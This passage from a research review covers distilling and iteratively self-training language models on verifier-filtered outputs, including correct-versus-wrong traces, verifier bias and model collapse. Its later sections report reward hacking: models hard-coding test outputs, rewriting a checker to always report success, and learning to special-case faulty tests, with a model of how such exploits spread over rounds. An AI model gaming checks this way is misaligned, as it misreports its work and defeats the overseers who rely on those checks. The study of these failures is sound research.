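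The GSM8K comparison has a different weakness. The teacher produced wrong solutions for only 594 problems, so Chandra and colleagues matched them with 594 correct solutions chosen at random from a much larger set. The wrong solutions therefore came from harder problems than the correct ones, and training on harder problems may have made up for the errors.

Countdown shows most clearly that correctness can matter. Training on correct answers led to about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones, though the same teacher wrote both sets and each contained 7,131 examples. For instance, if the task is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct solution is 86 − 50 + 63 − 42, and a wrong one is 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. The wrong solution still uses each number once and follows the rules, so a student can learn the form of an answer from it, but not how to reach the target, which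 is the hard part of the puzzle.

### Wrong steps with correct final answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) deliberately built traces with wrong steps for questions about a supplied text. Correct traces named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact, while wrong traces named another type and quoted an irrelevant fact. Every training example ended with the correct answer, even when its trace was wrong.

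| Test and student | Answer only | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

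Training on wrong traces helped the two small students on CoTemp QA, a set of questions about what else was true during a given event. Wrong traces did worse than correct ones with the larger student and on MARCO QA, whose questions are real search queries. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the structure of a trace but not its meaning.

On CoTemp QA, a student could learn to answer from training on answers alone, so a student trained on wrong traces may have learned to ignore them. A student trained on correct traces has more reason to rely on the trace it writes, and Qwen3-1.7B named the wrong question type more than half the time. This explanation would not apply to long calculations, where a model needs the intermediate results to reach the answer.

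### Four explanations and how to separate them

These results have at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Experiments could test each one.

| Explanation | Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher was already mostly right | Repeat the filtering with a teacher that is right half the time | Filtering starts to help |
| The filter removed hard problems | Replace each wrong solution with a correct one to the same problem | The corrected set gives a better model |
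| Wrong solutions contain many valid steps | Corrupt the steps, but keep the problems, length and style | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Text close to the student's own is easier to learn | Train students from two model families on solutions from both | Each student learns more from its own family |

OpenThoughts may have found no gain from filtering because most of the teacher's answers were already correct. Training on the random half raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the three mathematics benchmarks by about 19 points, from about 46 to 64.8. If 95% of R1's answers were correct, and the benefit rose almost linearly with precision as it did in the APPS experiments, a perfect filter would add only about one point. An experiment with standard errors of one point could easily miss that. But this can't explain the 3.4-point loss from GPT verification, or why some students improve when all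 their training answers are wrong.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) comes close to the proposed test with a less reliable teacher. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, and a program accepted 22,222 of the 48,000, or 46%. Base models trained only on the rejected solutions still made most of the gains of those trained only on the accepted ones. The pattern extended to science, code and general reasoning. A likely reason is that these models mainly needed to learn to write long, step-by-step solutions, and both sets contained thousands of examples.

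### What the filter removes along with the errors

A filter that rejects wrong answers also rejects many of the hardest problems, as the earlier pass-rate calculations showed. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 unfiltered traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model trained on all the traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on another mathematics competition, while the model trained on the filtered traces scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The difference on AIME is only two problems. The filter removed more than half the data, mostly long traces on difficult problems, so the lower scores could come from losing hard problems, from having less data, or from both.

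Long traces seem to be valuable. When Guha and colleagues removed all traces longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 examples, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 42.3, though this also left less data to train on. Filtering for correct answers may unintentionally remove long traces too, to a lesser extent.

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, compared the effects of data quality and quantity in a small experiment on questions about dates. A GPT-3 teacher gave 170 correct answers, but a manual check found that only 123 had sound reasoning. A 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 60.4% when trained on all 170, 55.0% when trained on the 123 with sound reasoning, and 50.5% when trained on 123 from the unchecked set. Sound reasoning therefore helped when the sets were the same size, but not enough to make up for losing 47 examples.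 The test had only 111 questions, so the gaps between successive scores are five or six answers. A 1.3-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern with wider gaps, scoring 38.7%, 28.8% and 18.9% in the same order.

When the generator never solves a problem, extra sampling can't replace the attempts a filter removes. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the generator solved only 768 of a set of proof problems unaided. Training on those solutions raised the number of attempts scoring at least 6 from 20 to 29, all on the same five problems. Inserting hints into the generator's failed attempts made many more problems usable, and training on the resulting traces gave 41 such attempts on six problems.

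A different kind of filter did help in that study. Removing 121 traces with generation faults, such as leaked fragments of hidden reasoning, raised the number of high-scoring attempts from 25 to 41. Removing another 219 traces that had made no progress even with the maximum level of hints mainly helped the student finish its answers. So filtering can matter a great deal when it targets a defect that the student would otherwise copy.

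The best evidence that losing problems to filtering obscures the benefit of correctness comes from comparisons on identical problems. In the coding experiments by Gureja and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, described in the previous section, training on correct programs produced better models than training on wrong programs for the same problems. OpenThoughts could run this test by replacing each rejected answer with an accepted one to the same question, and by reporting separately on questions for which R1 never gave an acceptable answer.

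### How wrong is a wrong solution?

A final answer is a poor measure of how much of a solution is sound. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many ways a student can choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One of the teacher model's solutions counts some combinations twice and omits others, but still arrives at the correct total of 9. Another correctly divides the problem into three cases but miscounts two of them and gets 15. Checking only the final answer would accept the first solution and reject the second, although the second has the better method.

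Chandra and colleagues checked some of the teacher's solutions by hand. Four of the ten with correct answers had faulty reasoning, and six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor faults. With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher, two of the correct solutions had faulty reasoning and seven of the wrong ones had only minor faults. These samples are too small for reliable percentages, but they make it less surprising that the two training sets gave similar results.

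To test how much error a student can tolerate, the teacher was asked to write solutions that were wrong throughout. For a problem in which 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, one solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24. Gemma-2-2B was then fine-tuned on mixtures of these wrong solutions and correct-answer solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy was 23% with no wrong solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when they made up all of it. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training only on wrong solutions made it worse.

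Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as the mixture with a quarter corrupted. This strongly supports the idea that wrong solutions are useful because of their valid steps. It also shows that the content of the steps matters, at least in mathematics, and that wrong answers still help only when the mistakes are ones a competent model makes in a real attempt at the problem.

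### Correct data and learnable data

A solution is learnable if the student improves by imitating it, so learnability depends partly on the student, whereas correctness depends only on the solution and the problem. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) lists missing steps, needless elaboration and unfamiliar expression as reasons why a correct trace can be hard to learn from. Its remedy is to have another model revise the student's own attempts that reached the right answer.

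*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of solutions, one written by a generator that could see the answer and one written by the same generator without it. The problems, correctness filter and training method were also the same. Every solution passed the filter, but students learned less from those written with the answer visible. STaR's hints carry the same risk because they also show the generator the answer.

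Chandra and colleagues used the student's loss at the start of training to measure how close a text was to the student's own. The loss was 0.86 on human solutions to MATH problems and 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's solutions, so the teacher's text was easier for the student to predict. They then had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Paraphrasing raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger student reached 34% when trained on the teacher's own correct solutions, which was worse than with the paraphrases. On MBPP, paraphrasing raised the scores of three students by 5 to 18 points.

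The seven-point gain from paraphrasing is real, but familiarity may not be its cause. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. This is a drop in loss of 0.03 nats per token, which seems small for a gain of that size. Paraphrasing may also have changed the format. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with the final-answer line that the prompt asks for, while the human solution does not. Adding that line to the unparaphrased human solutions would be a simple way to check whether format explains the gain.

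Other results show that familiarity alone does not make training data effective. The fully corrupted solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the correct ones, yet produced the worst model. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% after training on its own correct solutions and 23% after training on its teacher's, though there were only 1,295 of its own and 5,809 of the teacher's. On-policy training uses the student's own outputs, which are as familiar as data can be, but it relies on a teacher or a verifier to supply the corrections.

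Familiarity might also explain why QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 in OpenThoughts, since QwQ and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Guha and colleagues trained a Llama model on their final data and it improved greatly, but they did not compare teachers for that model. If R1 were the better teacher for Llama, QwQ probably led because it shared a model family with the student, but if QwQ were better again, its traces probably have some quality that helps any student.

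An experiment could separate the effect of a solution's correctness from the effect of its familiarity to the student. A developer would take problems for which one generator had produced both a correct and a wrong solution, and have the student reword each solution without changing its steps. This would give four training sets on the same problems: original correct, reworded correct, original wrong and reworded wrong solutions. If familiarity matters more, training on the reworded wrong solutions should give better results than training on the original correct ones. The developer would need to check the reworded solutions again, because the student may correct a mistake while rewording it.

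## Repeating the loop: improvement, plateau and drift towards the verifier

The experiments on correct and learnable data mostly trained each model once. Many developers repeat the cycle, using the model from one round to generate the candidate outputs for the next. Small differences in how often the verifier accepts different kinds of output then compound, which can make the model better or worse.

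### How a rare exploit can take over

An exploit is an output that passes the verifier without doing what the prompt asks, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected results. Suppose a generator answers correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of those answers. Another 2% of outputs use an exploit that always passes, and the remaining 68% are ordinary mistakes that never pass. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 240 correct answers and 20 exploits. If the next model exactly copies the distribution of accepted outputs, exploits make up about 8% of its outputs.

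Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts output $y$. After $t$ rounds of exact copying,

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,a(y)^t.$$

The odds of an exploit to a correct answer start at 2:30 and grow by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, in every round.

| Rounds completed | Correct | Exploit | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 26% |
| 1 | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
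| 10 | 62% | 38% | 88% |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 97% |

Accuracy peaks after the first round and then falls, while the pass rate keeps rising. A developer who tracks only the pass rate would see steady progress, even though exploits outnumber correct answers from round 13 onwards.

By contrast, mistakes that the verifier accepts at random become rarer with each round. If the verifier also accepts 10% of ordinary mistakes, chosen at random each time, the odds of a mistake to a correct answer start at 68:30 and shrink by a factor of eight per round. After three rounds, there is less than one mistake for every 200 correct answers. The exploit still grows relative to the correct answers as fast as before. The number of wrong outputs that pass is therefore the main concern for a single round, but over many rounds it matters more which kind of output passes most often.

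The growth depends on the assumption that a fifth of the correct answers fail again in every round. This can happen if a judge model gives varying verdicts on the same text, or if the generator keeps making small formatting slips. If the verifier always rejects the same fifth, such as every answer in one notation, a model that copies exactly stops writing such answers after one round. Everything it writes then passes, and the exploit's share stays at 8%. Real models copy imperfectly and still produce some outputs that fail, so the verifier continues to affect later rounds.

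Restarting from the original weights in each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, does not stop the growth under exact copying, because the data still come from the latest model. Adding trusted correct answers from outside the loop can stop it. If these answers make up a share $\lambda$ of every training set, a rare exploit grows only when $1.25(1-\lambda)$ exceeds 1, so a share of 20% is enough. With a share of 10%, the exploit levels off at half of all outputs.

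### Experiments on exploitable tasks

The LessWrong post *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* describes an early experiment with expert iteration that used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment had eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which an undesirable answer earned the highest score. The four training sets rewarded faults already seen in real models, such as agreeing with the user's opinion. The four test sets rewarded other exploits. In one of them, the model chose between a correct program that failed an incorrect test and a program that hard-coded the expected results.

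In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every selected prompt five times, an evaluator picked the highest-scoring answer, and the model trained on 100 such answers from each training set. The rate of exploiting on the four test sets rose 2.6-fold on average, with increases ranging from 1 percentage point on an email-sorting task to 19 points on the choice between programs. The model's written reasoning also mentioned what the user believed and how its answer would score more often.

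The rise on the training tasks is unsurprising, because the exploit always scored higher than correct answers. The spread to other tasks is more notable. The recursion above cannot produce it, because it treats each prompt separately, but in a network, shared weights can carry a habit rewarded on one task over to others. The result is now mostly of historical interest, since the model is old and the tasks are artificial, and an attempt to run the same loop on GPT-4 failed because of rate limits.

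The closest newer test uses reinforcement learning instead of repeated fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a Countdown puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the checker so that it always reported success. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the usual filter kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were exploits.

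Only two of eight models learned to exploit the checker when they went straight into reinforcement learning with its verdict as the reward. Several of the others learned to do so when they trained on the filtered solutions first. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began reinforcement learning with almost no exploits and finished with exploits in 96% of its answers under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same preparation. Later training can therefore amplify a small share of exploits in selected data, but does not always do so.

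In further runs, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how fast exploiting spread, and all three runs ended with the model exploiting the checker about 80% of the time. The recursion predicts this, because a higher starting share shortens the process but does not change the endpoint. Two Qwen models did not fit the prediction, since their runs with 5% exploits levelled off at about 19% and 40%, below their runs with higher shares. The share also seems to matter more than the number of exploits. After training on the full set, Llama-3.2-3B exploited the checker less than 20% of the time, even though that set contained nearly twice as many exploits as the 2,000-example set with 5%.

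### Model collapse and a biased verifier

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Without a filter, each round adds the sampling errors of its own data to those of earlier rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, ask how a verifier changes this. They study linear regression, where each observation is

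$$y=x^{\top}\theta^{*}+\xi,$$

with $x$ a list of inputs, $\theta^{*}$ the true coefficients and $\xi$ random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A first estimate $\hat\theta^0$ comes from real data. In each round the current estimate generates new values of $y$, the verifier filters them, and the next estimate comes from the accepted values alone.

The verifier has an approximate idea of the truth, which consists of a centre $\theta_c$ and a radius $r$ around it within which $\theta^{*}$ lies. It accepts an example if

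$$|y-x^{\top}\theta_c|\le r\,\|x\|+\sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance from $\theta_c$ to $\theta^{*}$ is the verifier's bias. A smaller $r$ makes the verifier more selective.

Suppose a model is estimating a number whose true value is 0.3, and the verifier accepts values between −1 and 1, a range centred on 0. The model's first estimate is 1. In each round, it generates values around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1, then takes the average of the accepted values as its next estimate. With unlimited samples, the next three estimates are 0.28, 0.08 and 0.02. The error falls from 0.70 to 0.02 in the first round, then rises to 0.22 and 0.28 as the estimate passes the true value and approaches the verifier's centre. If the verifier instead accepts values between −2 and 2, the first round only brings the estimate down to 0.72, but the estimates still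 converge to 0.

In this example, the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same value, yet filtering has an effect in every round. The model can adjust only its average, so it keeps generating values with the full spread, and the verifier keeps rejecting those furthest from its own centre. A model that could copy the accepted values exactly would stop changing after one round.

#### One round trades variance for bias

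Yi and colleagues split the error after one round into the sampling noise of the new data, the part of the first estimate's variance that survives the filter, and the bias that the verifier introduces. With an unbiased verifier, the mean squared error (MSE) along each direction is approximately

$$\mathrm{MSE}_1\approx m^2\,\mathrm{MSE}_0+\frac{\sigma^2 m}{n_1},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of accepted examples and $m$, which lies between 0 and 1, is smaller for a more selective verifier. Since $m^2$ is below 1, enough accepted data always reduces the error.

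In the single-number case, with acceptance between −1 and 1, $m$ is about 0.29 near the centre. If the first estimate is the average of 100 real observations, its mean squared error is 0.01. One round with unlimited samples and an unbiased verifier reduces this to 0.0008. If the verifier's centre is 0.05 from the truth, the error falls only to about 0.002. If the centre is 0.3 away, the error rises to about 0.046, more than four times its original value. The same verifier can therefore help a model with little real data and harm one that already has a good estimate.

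This trade-off is gradual, unlike the sharp breakdown point in the theorem of Feng and colleagues.

#### Many rounds lead to the verifier's centre

Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's centre. For a suitable choice of inputs, Yi and colleagues prove that

$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+d\,\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}},$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1, $d$ is the number of coefficients and $n_j$ counts the accepted examples per direction at step $j$. The first term shrinks in every round, so the starting point gradually stops mattering. The second term is sampling noise, and it vanishes if the amount of accepted data grows without limit. The estimate then converges to $\theta_c$, whatever the truth is.

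With an unbiased verifier, the model therefore converges to the truth over repeated rounds, though one round is not enough even with unlimited samples. A slightly biased verifier usually brings early gains, followed by a plateau or a decline. A strongly biased one can leave the model worse than at the start. A stricter threshold speeds up convergence without changing the endpoint, so with the same biased verifier the model only reaches the wrong answer sooner.

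The theorem assumes a single correct set of coefficients and a fixed verifier. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text may have no single correct distribution to converge to. The exploit recursion has no such requirement and leads to a similar conclusion, since exact copying eventually leaves only the outputs the verifier is most likely to accept.

### Tests on handwritten digits and news summaries

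Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on a small image generator, which they trained on 500 pictures from MNIST. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that it rated most realistic, and they retrained the generator on those. They measured the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match. With the strongest verifier, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a verifier severely degraded the images.

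The generator improved because the strongest verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator had seen, and its verdicts conveyed some of that information. With verifiers trained on less data, performance plateaued early or declined. Improvement was also limited partly by a lack of variety, since the verifier rejected digits in unusual styles more often than typical ones.

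In the second test, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In each of 15 rounds, it was retrained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written references. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain.

The verifier and the final test both used word overlap with a reference, so this experiment could not have revealed a drift towards a faulty standard. The digit experiment offers some evidence that a poor verifier limits the model, but only the regression simulation directly shows convergence to the wrong answer.

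### When a model judges its own outputs

In both of these tests, the verifier had information that the generator lacked. A model that judges its own outputs has no such source, and can improve only if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the available improvement the generation-verification gap. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, it is

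$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w_g]\big)-J(f),$$

where $J$ is average accuracy and $f[w_g]$ is the generator's distribution after reweighting by the verifier's scores. If training copies that distribution with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, accuracy rises by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

For a single prompt with pass-fail verdicts, the gap is the precision of the selected data minus the generator's accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are then correct, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. The gap is zero if the model accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, however low that rate is.

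Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question and having a model judge each answer once. On mathematics, the smallest models tested had no positive gap with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, such as reasoning in writing before scoring an answer, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it.

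When the loop was repeated, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and it took no longer to do so for larger models than for smaller ones. The example suggests that this happens because the judge keeps making the same errors. If its errors were random, the second and third rounds would raise accuracy from 67% to 80% and then 89%. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, a model that copies the selected data exactly writes only answers that the judge accepts, so the gap is zero even though a third of the answers are wrong. Song and colleagues also found that the answers became less varied, which leaves less to select from and may explain part of the fall.

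Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that learning to solve problems does not reliably make a model a better judge, an improvement that could have let the loop continue. They used reinforcement learning with an answer key to train Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They had each model judge another model's solutions and measured its own accuracy on six benchmarks.

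| Model size | Judging: before | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judging and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse. Training to judge improved judging in all three models and left them about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. A developer who wants a self-judging loop to last might therefore do better to train the judge between rounds, though training the judge would still require an answer key.

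### One careful round of self-judging

A single round can bring large gains if the judging is strict enough. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions without answers. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and put every solution through three checks. The first reconstructed the question from the solution and compared it with the original, the second looked for factual and logical errors, and the third assessed correctness. Each check ran five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed all 15 runs.

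Qwen3-4B improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on the AIME 2026 competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another mathematics contest, an average gain of 8.4 points (the abstract's 16.7 is the sum of the two gains). In mathematics, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.6. On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made Qwen3-4B worse, so the extra training alone cannot explain the gains there.

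Requiring 15 favourable verdicts can make a weak judge strong if its errors are random. If the verdicts are independent, and the judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time, then 46% of correct solutions and 0.5% of wrong ones pass all 15 checks. Repetition does little to catch a mistake that the judge overlooks every time, which may be why the kind of check mattered as well as the number. Simply asking whether a solution was correct, also five times, gave an average gain of only 4.9 points.

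Lee and Liang also applied the same checks at test time without any training, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. The fine-tuned models, with one call each, did better in five of six comparisons, so training had evidently captured most of the benefit of the judge's checks. That result is little guide to a second round, which would have to find errors that the first set of checks missed. The process was not completely free of answer keys, because Lee and Liang used benchmarks with known answers to choose among versions of each trained model.

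### How far self-judging falls short of an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses by judging itself. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions and judged each one several times. Training used direct preference optimisation on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, so the results apply to imitation only by analogy.

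The experiments had two rounds, the first on puzzles with two or three people and the second on puzzles with four or five. In each round, the labels came either from the model's own judgments or from an answer key, which Qi and colleagues call an oracle. The table shows average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people, where the starting model scored 31.0%. Where the second round used the model's own judgments, the table shows the accuracy for the best of four acceptance thresholds.

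| First round | No second round | Second round self-judged | Second round with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | 40.7% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Answer key | 46.6% | 48.0% | 53.3% |

Self-judging gave most of the gain available in one round, but its scores fell further behind those from using the answer key, by 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. The final score depended more on the second verifier than on the first. A self-judged first round did not lower the final score if the second round used the answer key, and using the answer key first helped only modestly if self-judging followed. This resembles Yi and colleagues' theorem, in which the influence of the starting point fades, but two rounds of a different training method are weak support for it.

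Three self-judged rounds on the easier puzzles reached 44.1%, up from 43.3% after two. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, and other thresholds in the third round gave lower scores, so performance may already have levelled off.

Larger models came closer to the results of training with an answer key. The 12-billion-parameter version improved from 47.5% to 52.8% when it criticized and rewrote its own solutions, then trained on pairs in which a rewrite turned a rejected solution into an accepted one. One round with an answer key gave 53.6%. Training on its own rewrites left the 1-billion-parameter version at 7.8%, although training with an answer key raised it to 12.5%. When trained on general mathematics questions without checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500.

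### Reach and reliability

A higher score on the first attempt can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. With small K it mostly measures reliability, but as K grows it approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all.

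Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.5%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 64%.

Such a loss can arise because a problem without an accepted sample drops out of the data, while training on the other problems still changes the weights that the model uses for it. Copying the selected distribution exactly could never cause this loss, because it raises the success rate on every problem for which that distribution exists.

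Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, looked for this pattern in a setting without verifier errors. Qwen3-4B saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and had to write a short program to perform it. An interpreter then ran each program on further examples. In each of two rounds, the model trained on its own programs that had passed every check. Strozzi tested it on 200 easier and 200 harder tasks.

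| Tasks | Model | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The self-trained model was ahead with 8 attempts and behind with 64. It was behind at 64 attempts in all four independent training runs, on both sets of tasks. The second round of training also added less than the first. Averaged over the four runs, the gains at 8 attempts were 7.2 and then 1.9 points on the easier tasks, and 5.1 and then 2.8 points on the harder tasks.

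A developer could not have seen the narrowing in the training data, where the average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1 during the process. This average covers only solved tasks, so it excludes those the model could no longer solve.

The experiment measures only what the loop added after earlier training, because the model "before self-training" had already trained on easier tasks of the same kind. Strozzi trained each round only on that round's data to make any collapse visible, but this may have made the model forget more than it would have with the earlier data included. The experiment also covered only two rounds of one small model in one narrow domain, so it cannot establish what happens in general.

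In other experiments, training had mixed effects on the number of problems solved within many attempts. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), where models repair faulty workflows, one round of self-training raised the number of cases solved at the first attempt from 3 to 10 out of 32, but the number solved within 32 attempts stayed at 14. On the cases that remained unsolved, the share of duplicate plans rose from 57% to 84%. With other starting models, training increased the number of cases solved within a fixed number of attempts. Qi and colleagues found that pass@32 hardly changed on their puzzles. In the game-building experiment of Zhou and colleagues, however, three strict rounds raised the share of tasks with at least one working game in 32 attempts from 84% to 100%.

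*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) offers better evidence that repetition itself helps. Its model writes programming problems as well as solving them, and a formal proof system checks the solutions. With the total number of new problems fixed at about 4,000, spreading them over more rounds gave better results than using them all at once. Pass@1 rose from 28.0% to 46.9%, pass@5 from 50.6% to 62.9% and pass@10 from 60.0% to 66.7%. The advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows, which suggests that much of it comes from solving problems more reliably, and it might disappear at 64 attempts. But the problems also changed from round to round, so each round could include new ones that the current model solved only sometimes.

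These results are compatible if the outcome depends on why the starting model fails. A model that writes sensible games but makes the same few errors in the engine's scripting language can learn to avoid those errors by training on the tasks it solves, which then helps it on the tasks it doesn't. But if a model lacks the one idea needed to solve a problem, training on other problems doesn't help. In either case, if the model failed a problem in all eight attempts before training and solves it afterward, that is weak evidence of a new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will usually fail eight times in a row.

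When ordinary sampling finds no solutions, a developer has to change how candidates are generated. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) considers 197 problems that a model that had stopped improving failed to solve in 64 attempts each. Even with 128 attempts each, it found only one solution. Guided correction of the model's failed attempts, repeated for up to four rounds, produced verified solutions to 147 of the problems. Correcting each failure only once, with the same 64 attempts per problem, produced solutions to 102.

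## What an accepted output can teach that the verifier did not check

In both ordinary sampling and guided correction, the verifier checks only whether a solution works, but fine-tuning also trains on the tokens that didn't affect the verdict. Even a verifier with no false positives can therefore select data that teaches an unwanted habit.

### How an unchecked feature enters the data

Let $g$ be a feature that the verifier ignores, such as reasoning that discusses the test cases. If $P(g)$ is the share of the generator's outputs with this feature, $p_g$ the pass rate of those outputs and $p$ the overall pass rate, Bayes' rule gives the feature's share of the selected data:

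$$P^{+}(g)=P(g)\,\frac{p_g}{p}.$$

Suppose 40% of a generator's outputs discuss the tests, and 60% of those outputs pass, compared with 90% of the rest. Then 78% of all outputs pass, and filtering lowers the share that discuss the tests from 40% to 31%. If the student discussed the tests in 10% of its outputs before training, exact imitation of the selected data would still triple that rate, even though every selected answer is correct.

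When a model trains on its own accepted outputs to the same prompts, exact imitation changes how often an unchecked feature appears only if that feature makes passing more or less likely. The risk of learning unwanted features is greater when another model, or the same model with a different prompt, generated the outputs.

### Honest solutions that taught a model to exploit tests

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) studied a case with a different prompt. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required such special treatment, and the model treated the faulty case specially 28% of the time.

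Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem and kept only solutions that a language-model judge classified as honest. They then removed the instruction from the training examples, a change of prompt that they call recontextualization. The final set had 146 examples. They read many of these and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", then removed the two or three exploits they found that the judge had missed.

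After training, GPT-4o-mini exploited faulty tests significantly more often than before on new problems from the same set. When the training prompts kept the instruction to exploit the tests, the rate fell. Both training runs used only honest solutions, so the increase came from pairing those solutions with a prompt that did not ask for exploits.

The model probably learned this from the reasoning before each solution. In half of the reasoning texts, the model that wrote them mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three integers, and a test expected 20 where the right answer was 0. The model considered a workaround for the faulty test, but its program returned the true minimum. Azarbal and colleagues judged two of ten randomly sampled examples to be as suspicious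 as this one, one borderline and seven innocent.

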